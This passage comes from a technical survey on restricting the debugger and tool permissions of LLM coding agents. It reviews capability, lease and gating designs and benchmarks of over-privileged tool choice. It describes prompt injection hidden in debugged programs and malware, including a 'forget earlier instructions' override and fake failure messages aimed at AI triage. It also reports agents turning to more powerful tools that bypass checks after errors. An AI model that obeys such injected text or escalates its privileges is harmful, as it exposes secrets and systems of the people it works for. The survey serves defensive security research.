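| GPT-4o | 32.6% | 31.2% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 29.2% | 28.4% | 31.4% |

Adding pdb made almost no difference, much as Magnuson and colleagues later found, but the new commands helped every model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they also cost less than pdb, $1.28 per task compared with $1.62. The pdb agent tried debugging on 191 tasks, issued `next` about ten times on average, and abandoned the debugger in 53% of those tasks.

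The new list is shorter than pdb's, but it grants about as much authority, because `execute` accepts any Python statement and breakpoint conditions accept expressions. The agent seems to have rarely needed this freedom, though. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it used at least one of the eight commands on 71% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, but the researchers count only 44 tasks in which it used `execute`. In the one task they describe in detail, a bug in Django's template handling, the agent used `execute` to print two settings and saw that they were inconsistent. A command that could only read variables would have shown the same thing.

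The researchers also tested how much each part of the report contributed, this time on the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite. The agent solved 130 tasks without the reports, 142 when they contained only the executed statements and their effects, 145 with the arguments added, and 152 with the return values as well. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller gains could be due to chance. The overall gain suggests that a report with fixed contents, like the backtrace that kdb's inspect group allows, can provide much of what an agent needs from a debugger.

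Such a report would need changes to suit the example server. A report on `main` would list every variable that a statement modified, so it would include the access key once `load_config` stored it in `cfg`. The tool also reruns the program to produce its reports, about five times per task. Rerunning it is harmless in a benchmark's container, but on a server it could repeat real requests to the storage service.

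### Separate tools with the same powers

These experiments change both the form of an agent's tools and what the tools can do, so either could affect the results. Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Is in the Interface*, tried to vary only the form. They gave three models six different sets of tools with similar powers and ran each combination ten times on each of 65 real issues, for 11,700 runs. One set contained only a shell. Another added separate tools for searching, viewing, replacing text and creating files, all of which a shell can already do. A third had no shell tool, and the agent wrote blocks of Python instead.

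Each model's solve rate was broadly similar across all six sets, but the separate tools made the agents more consistent. Xu and colleagues estimated the chance that nine attempts at the same task would all succeed.

| Model | Shell only | Shell and separate tools |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 2.0% | 9.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 26.6% | 28.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.2% | 28.3% |

Qwen, the weakest model, improved most, probably because it had made the most mistakes with the shell. With separate tools, its broken edits fell from 1.64 per attempt to 0.19, and its malformed commands almost disappeared. The separate tools raised the cost for the two stronger models, because they needed several calls for work they would otherwise have combined in one shell command.

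Dividing an agent's powers among named tools didn't make it solve fewer tasks, which is somewhat encouraging for an owner who wants to grant operations one at a time. But the agents with separate tools could still use the shell, so the experiment doesn't show how they would perform without it.

The agent that wrote Python solved about as many tasks as the shell agent, in up to 41.6% fewer steps, even though it had no shell tool. Losing the shell is therefore not enough to explain the pdb agent's results. A more likely explanation is that agents need a convenient way to run a whole experiment at once, which they have with a Python script but not at a debugger prompt. This remains a guess because the models and tasks differ between the two studies.

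### Newer models on short programs

All the models in these comparisons are weaker than the best available now. In October 2026, Daxerer and colleagues tested newer ones: OpenAI's Sol 6.1 and Luna 6, and the open-weight Qwen 3.8. They planted 610 single-line faults in solutions to programming puzzles, most of them under 25 lines long. They then used five methods to rewrite the faulty programs into 3,022 new versions that behaved the same, partly so that the models couldn't rely on memory of the originals. The agent received the faulty program and a description of the puzzle, and had to name the faulty line.

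In one setting, the agent could only read the code. In a second, it could also run its own Python scripts and use a debugger like pdb as it chose. In a third, it had the same tools and was told to gather evidence from the running program. These are the results for the rewritten programs.

| Model | Reading only | Tools optional | Tools encouraged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna 6 | 96.7% | 98.2% | 98.8% |
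| Qwen 3.8 | 97.9% | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| Sol 6.1 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The agents could find nearly every fault by reading the code alone. When the tools were optional, they used the debugger in 0.2% to 6.2% of attempts, and otherwise ran scripts or just answered. Encouraging them to use the tools removed more than 60% of the errors that Luna and Qwen had made, but multiplied token use by 15 to 27. Many of those errors involved a condition that the researchers had rewritten as a double negative. The models mistook this condition for the fault, but running the program showed that it worked correctly.

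For faults like these, an agent needs only read access to the source code, not a debugger. The null pointer in the example server might well be such a fault, since the missing check is visible in `greet`. But Daxerer and colleagues caution that their result doesn't extend directly to large codebases, vague specifications or faults that span several statements. The result also concerns only finding the fault. When a server fails after a week of live traffic, an agent has much less information and no precise description of what the program should do.

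### What this implies for a smaller command set

Magnuson and colleagues' agent solved fewer tasks, by 7 to 16 points, when it had pdb instead of the shell. They describe no filter on its pdb commands, and without one the agent could still have run any Python code. The drop therefore does not measure the effect of restricting a debugger, and the agent's authority may have shrunk very little. The sandbox, rather than the choice of pdb, kept the agent away from the rest of the machine.

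A real restriction could reduce performance by more or less than that. None of these studies used GDB or LLDB, and they mostly measured repair, which requires editing and testing. An agent that only has to explain a crash can manage with fewer commands. For GDB, the useful experiment would compare an agent that has `bt`, `info args` and `list` with one that also has `print`.

The way agents used their debuggers suggests that refusing dangerous commands might reduce their performance only slightly. ChatDBG's model mostly used its commands to find source code and print values, and most of the questions that Garg and Huang collected concern the program's state. But these agents could choose only from the commands they had, and a command they seldom used may have been essential when they did use it. The nearest direct measurement comes from InspectCoder, which repaired about four percentage points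 fewer practical tasks when it couldn't change the running program. That experiment withheld only one kind of effect, in short Python programs, and there is no equivalent figure for function calls, free-form expressions or access to the host.

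## Granting tools to agents task by task

The command sets and permission settings described so far mostly stay the same whatever the user asks the agent to do. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains why fixed permissions suit agents badly. An Android app has a fixed job. Its developer chooses permissions for that job, the user sees them when installing the app, and an analyst can read the code to check whether the app needs them. An agent's job comes from a request in ordinary language, so there is no such code to check, and the next request may need different permissions.

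In one example, a user asks a browser agent to comment on GitLab issue 745 that the work is done. The agent only needs to open that issue and write in its comment box. The user then asks for a summary of the same issue, which only requires reading. The system could erase the agent's context and work out the new permissions from scratch, but the agent would lose what it had learned. If the system keeps the context, it has to choose the new permissions while the context contains text that a stranger may have written.

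The same thing can happen with the example server. To answer "why does it crash for zoe?", the agent needs to read `u` and `id`. If the programmer then asks whether the server loaded the right configuration, the agent needs parts of `cfg`, which it had no reason to read for the first question. By then its context also contains text from a client's request.

Christodorescu and colleagues leave the solution to future research. They want policy languages precise enough for software to work out how each new rule changes an agent's total rights. Others have proposed more concrete schemes, which differ mainly in who decides what a task needs.

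### A capability for one tool call

Acharya and Gupta (2026), in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, apply Dennis and Van Horn's idea of a capability to MCP tools. In their design, MCPShield, a capability has five parts:

```
c = (tool, params, scope, ttl, signature)
```

`params` limits the parameters the agent may use, `scope` is read, write or execute, and `ttl` is the time until the capability expires. The signature ties the capability to whoever issued it, so the agent can't make its own. Before each call, MCPShield would check that the agent holds a valid capability for the tool, the arguments fit `params`, the operation is within `scope`, and the capability hasn't expired.

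Suppose an owner offers GDB's `print` as an MCP tool called `gdb_print`, whose only parameter, `expression`, accepts any text. The owner issues a capability for this tool and parameter with the scope "read" and a ten-minute lifetime. The agent then makes four calls.

| Value of `expression` | What the check records | What GDB does |
|---|---|---|
| `id` | Valid tool, permitted parameter, read, not expired | Reads the requested name |
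| `cfg->key` | The same | Reads the access key |
| `u->name = cfg->key` | The same | Overwrites a pointer in the server |
| `find_user(cfg, id)` | The same | Runs the server's code, which may contact the storage service |

The middle column is based on the assumption that the checker takes the operation type from the tool's label. Acharya and Gupta don't specify another way to determine it, and none of the five parts records whether an expression writes to memory or calls a function. The checker would have to parse the C expression, or GDB would have to enforce the limit. With `may-write-memory`, `may-write-registers` and `may-call-functions` turned off, the label "read" would be accurate for the target but not for the host.

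The owner could also narrow `params` to the exact texts `u` and `id`. That would block the other three calls, but the owner would have to predict every variable the agent might need. Even then, `id` could refer to different variables depending on which frame GDB has selected.

A second kind of rule in MCPShield lets the owner allow, deny or log the use of one tool after another. Acharya and Gupta's example is an agent that reads a file and then emails it, where neither step is harmful alone. On the example server, such a rule could forbid `continue` after `set var`. But if `gdb_print` accepts assignments, the agent can change the variable with `gdb_print` and then continue, and forbidding that pair would also block normal debugging.

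The design also labels data by the server it came from and blocks restricted data from going to a less trusted one. This could stop an agent from passing the access key to an outside service, but it would treat `id` the same way because both values come from the debugger. Acharya and Gupta acknowledge that nobody has a practical way to track individual pieces of data through a model's reasoning.

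MCPShield exists only as a design. Acharya and Gupta list 23 kinds of attack and estimate that none of 12 existing defences covers more than 34% of them. They estimate that MCPShield would cover 21, or 91%, and that its capability layer alone would cover 17%. They calculated these percentages by matching defences to attacks on paper. They also estimate a delay of 4 to 9 milliseconds per call, based on figures for similar components in other systems.

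### Short-lived grants from several sources

*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes a prototype, IntentCap, that creates a new grant, or lease, for each task. A language model drafts the lease and deterministic code decides whether to accept it, so a mistaken or manipulated model cannot approve its own request.

In IntentCap's example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and open one GitHub issue in a named repository. Hidden text in a PDF names a different repository. A list of permitted tools wouldn't stop the agent from opening the issue there, because the task requires the tool that creates issues. IntentCap requires the repository's name to come from the user's message. The checker looks for where in the message the draft lease copied the name from, and refuses the call if it finds no source. An accepted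 lease covers one issue and expires after its first use.

Each field of a lease can come from only one of four sources. The last column of the table shows the scheme applied to the example server.

| Source | What it can supply | When debugging the server |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | The goal, chosen objects, destinations and approvals | Which core dump or process to open |
| Workflow instructions | The procedure | Look at the call stack before running anything |
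| Tool descriptions | The parameters each tool accepts | `expression` takes text |
| The running environment | Observed values | The backtrace, `u` and `id` |

This would work well for choosing the target. Only the user's request may supply that field, so text in a crash report couldn't redirect the debugger to another process. Choosing variables is harder, because `id` isn't in the request. If the lease lets only the user supply variable names, the agent can't inspect other variables that its evidence points to, but if the lease accepts names from the running environment, text in the target can influence what the agent reads. The programmer could authorise a limited choice, such as any argument of `handle`, but would first need to know that `handle` matters.

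Zheng and colleagues replayed events from four existing agent benchmarks through the checker. It accepted none of the 3,746 events that it should have treated as unsafe, and it covered all 3,813 legitimate actions in a customer-service test. To test whether separating the sources was responsible, they merged all four sources into one trusted source. The checker then wrongly accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have refused, or 94%. This is strong evidence for keeping the sources separate, at least on recorded events. The researchers have not yet measured how often complete attacks succeed, how much delay the checks add, or how well the system resists attacks on its labelling of sources.

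Leases can also depend on what an agent has already seen. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes *elastic least privilege*, in which an agent starts with a few permanent rights and uses a budget to lease others temporarily. More powerful rights use more of the budget and expire sooner. In the paper's example, a read lease lasts up to 60 minutes and a write lease up to 20. When a lease expires or the budget runs out, a separate program withdraws the rights without needing the agent's cooperation.

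The proposal also forbids one session from combining untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to communicate externally or change something. A session still counts as having the first two after the agent loses the rights that exposed it to them, because the text is still in its context. This rule fits a debugger rather well. On the live server, a client's request is untrusted input and the access key is sensitive. An agent that had read both could no longer use `continue`, since the server would then send replies to clients. A core dump would still be safe to read under this rule, provided the agent had no other tool that could reach the network. So far the proposal is supported only by a worked example and a small simulation, with numbers chosen to illustrate its behaviour.

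### Showing the agent only the next tools

A harness can also keep a tool off the model's tool list until the task requires it. Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, call their version of this risk-aware causal gating. An agent that only has to summarise an email never sees the tool for sending one. If the task is to reply, the harness adds the tool once a trusted step has confirmed the recipient.

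The method needs a description of what each tool requires, what it produces, how risky it is and what authorisation it needs. A planner searches for a sequence of tools that leads from the current state to the goal, and chooses the one with the lowest score:

```
score = number of steps + λ × total risk
```

A low-risk tool adds 0 to the total risk, a medium-risk tool adds 1 and a high-risk tool adds 4. The owner chooses λ, which sets how many extra steps are worth taking to avoid a risk. The harness then shows the model the first tools in the chosen sequence, except any risky ones that lack authorisation.

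For example, suppose a test copy of the server has stopped at the start of `handle`, and the agent has to check whether `find_user` returns a null pointer. It could issue `print find_user(cfg, id)`, which takes one step, or `break find_user`, `continue` and `finish`, which take three. If the owner rates `print` as high risk and the other three as low risk, the first route scores 1 + 4λ and the second scores 3. The planner chooses the second whenever λ is above 0.5. At Iyer and Suresh Babu's default of λ = 2, the scores are 9 and 3. Hiding `print` would also block `print id`, but the agent can use `info args` instead.

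Tests of the method used 100 simulated tools for calendars, email and files. In the main test, the agent was a simple program that carried out any injected instruction if the necessary tool was visible, which is the worst case.

| Tools visible to the agent | Risky tools visible per step | Tasks completed | Injected calls that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 26.00 | 100% | 100% |
| The ten best keyword matches | 2.66 | 100% | 100% |
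| Those it could run at that point | 1.51 | 100% | 75% |
| Those on the shortest route to the goal | 0.20 | 100% | 25% |
| Those chosen by risk-aware gating, with λ = 2 | 0.18 | 100% | 0% |

The researchers then tested gating with seven language models, including Claude Opus 4 and Amazon's Nova Premier. For every model, gating reduced the rate of injected high-risk calls from 25% with the shortest-route method to zero. All seven still completed every task that legitimately needed a risky tool, using about 17% more tokens on average.

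The zeros follow from the design, since the models couldn't call tools that the harness had hidden. The completion rate is more informative, because hiding tools could easily block legitimate work. But the steps needed to complete these tasks were known in advance, which is usually not true of debugging.

Iyer and Suresh Babu also state that gating doesn't stop an agent from passing bad arguments to an authorised tool. This is a serious gap for `print`, because almost all of its danger comes from its argument. The defence also fails if an attacker's text can set the variable that records an authorisation.

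### Whether agents choose the weaker tool

If an owner gives an agent both weak and powerful tools instead of granting them task by task, the model may choose a more powerful tool than it needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark called ToolPrivBench and reported that 6 of 11 agents chose over-privileged tools in more than 30% of cases, across 544 scenarios. Parkinson and colleagues cite this result in their case for elastic least privilege.

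Each scenario has a task and six simulated tools, any of which can complete it. Three have limited privileges, and three have more privileges than the task needs. In one scenario, the agent has to record an employee's change of manager. It can use the ordinary personnel system or write directly to the database, bypassing the usual checks. The weaker tools sometimes return temporary errors that have nothing to do with privileges. The benchmark counts a failure if the agent uses a powerful tool within five turns while it still has a weaker one to try.

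The rates ranged from 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to under 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Errors made GPT-5.2 much more likely to choose a powerful tool. It did so straight away in only 5 scenarios, but in 13 after trying one weaker tool and in 35 after trying two. General safety training, which taught models to refuse harmful requests, didn't reliably help. One model's rate fell from 68.8% to 62.5%, while another's rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training models specifically to use fewer privileges worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%.

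In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (October 2026), Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues ran the same scenarios on eight models. They labelled each tool with its type of access and a cost from 1 to 10, and separately tried instructing the models to follow least privilege. These are the results for Qwen3.5-397B, on which combining the labels and the instruction worked best.

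| What the agent received | Used a powerful tool before trying every weaker one | Used a powerful tool at any point | Finished without a powerful tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The first column of figures, the benchmark's own measure, makes the labels look more effective than they were. With labels alone, the agent often tried each of the three weaker tools once, got an error each time, and then used a powerful tool anyway. A second call to any of the weaker tools would have worked.

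The rates also depend on the test conditions. Llama-3.1-8B scored 55.9% in the original study but 12.9% in this one. In a version without errors, two smaller Qwen models used powerful tools in 8.1% and 6.1% of scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never chose a powerful tool too early, but it completed only 19.9% of the tasks without labels or instructions, usually because it stopped and reported the errors.

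Debuggers produce many errors, as InspectCoder's early experiments with pdb showed. An agent that has both `info args` and `print` could well switch to `print` after the first one fails, and then to a shell. The benchmark includes coding and database tasks but no debugger commands, so its results don't show how often this would happen with a debugger. They still give an owner good reason to withhold `print` rather than ask the agent to avoid it. Parkinson and colleagues likewise recommend using labels alongside enforcement, not in place of it.

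### Instructions hidden in the target

A model may also choose a harmful command because it obeys text in the target. Debugger output puts strings from the target's memory into the same context as the programmer's request, and a model that obeys them becomes a confused deputy for whoever wrote them. The writer could be any client of the example server or, when the target is a stranger's program, that program's author.

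Malware authors have already tried to manipulate AI analysis tools. In June 2025, someone uploaded a sample named Skynet to VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files. Check Point Research found that the sample contained text addressed to these tools. According to the AI Incident Database, the text included instructions to forget earlier instructions and report "NO MALWARE DETECTED". The attempt failed against both Check Point's own model and GPT-4.1.

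In June 2026, SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* described a more elaborate case, a program that steals information from Macs and contains fake system messages meant to make an AI agent think its own session has failed. SentinelLABS links the program with high confidence to a group of attacks aligned with North Korea. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *macOS Backdoor Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Triage*, the 38 messages warn of expired tokens, disk errors and repeated failures to make the agent give up or refuse to continue. An agent reading this program's memory in a debugger could see the same messages, and real debugger sessions fail in similar ways.

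Both samples targeted malware-analysis tools rather than agents using GDB to fix a crash. *When Binaries Talk Back* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reports the closest controlled experiment, which is also about malware analysis. Misleading text was put into 20 test programs, and two models analysed each one. The models proposed the unsafe action that the text suggested in 35 of 40 cases, and in none of the 40 cases without the text.

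Presenting everything from the program explicitly as data, separate from the analyst's instructions, reduced unsafe proposals from 35 to 15. A check outside the model then refused all 15 and allowed all 40 matching requests that came from the analyst.

Text in a target can mislead a model even when the text contains no instructions. For example, a program that doesn't steal passwords might contain a string with the false claim that it does. If several tools display the string, a model can mistake the copies for independent evidence. Santos-Grueiro tested this with 16 further programs and three analysis tools, Ghidra, r2pipe and angr. A check that counted each tool's output separately accepted the false claim in all 32 reports. A check that grouped outputs with a common origin accepted none of the false claims and all 32 true ones. A model using only GDB can make the same mistake, since a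 client's text may appear in the output of `bt`, `info args` and `print id`.

### What limits the damage

None of these defences can guarantee that a model will ignore hostile text, so the damage depends mostly on what the agent can do if it obeys. Suppose a client's request leads an agent with unrestricted `print` to read the access key and send it out through `$_shell`. MCPShield's capability check would not stop either step if it accepted any expression as an argument to `print`. Risk-aware gating would help if it kept `print` hidden, but not once the agent was allowed to use it.

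GDB's `may-` settings apply regardless of why the model issues a command, but they don't protect the key, so the owner still has to use a dummy key or remove the ways to send the real one out. If the agent has only `bt`, `info args` and `list` on a core dump of this server, hostile text can do little except corrupt the diagnosis. That could still cause harm, because the programmer might act on a false explanation or accept a bad repair.

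Short leases give an attacker less time, but they do little to protect a secret that a single `print cfg.key` can reveal. Expiry is more useful for permission to control execution or attach to new processes, provided that somebody also removes any breakpoints the agent left behind.

None of the papers on MCPShield, IntentCap, risk-aware gating, elastic least privilege or over-privileged tool choice tested a debugger. Santos-Grueiro tested tools for analysing compiled programs, which is similar work, but did not test an agent operating GDB or LLDB. Sun and colleagues built an agent that operates GDB, and their system checks its commands before running them. The check catches invalid commands the model has made up, but it isn't meant to limit what valid commands can do.
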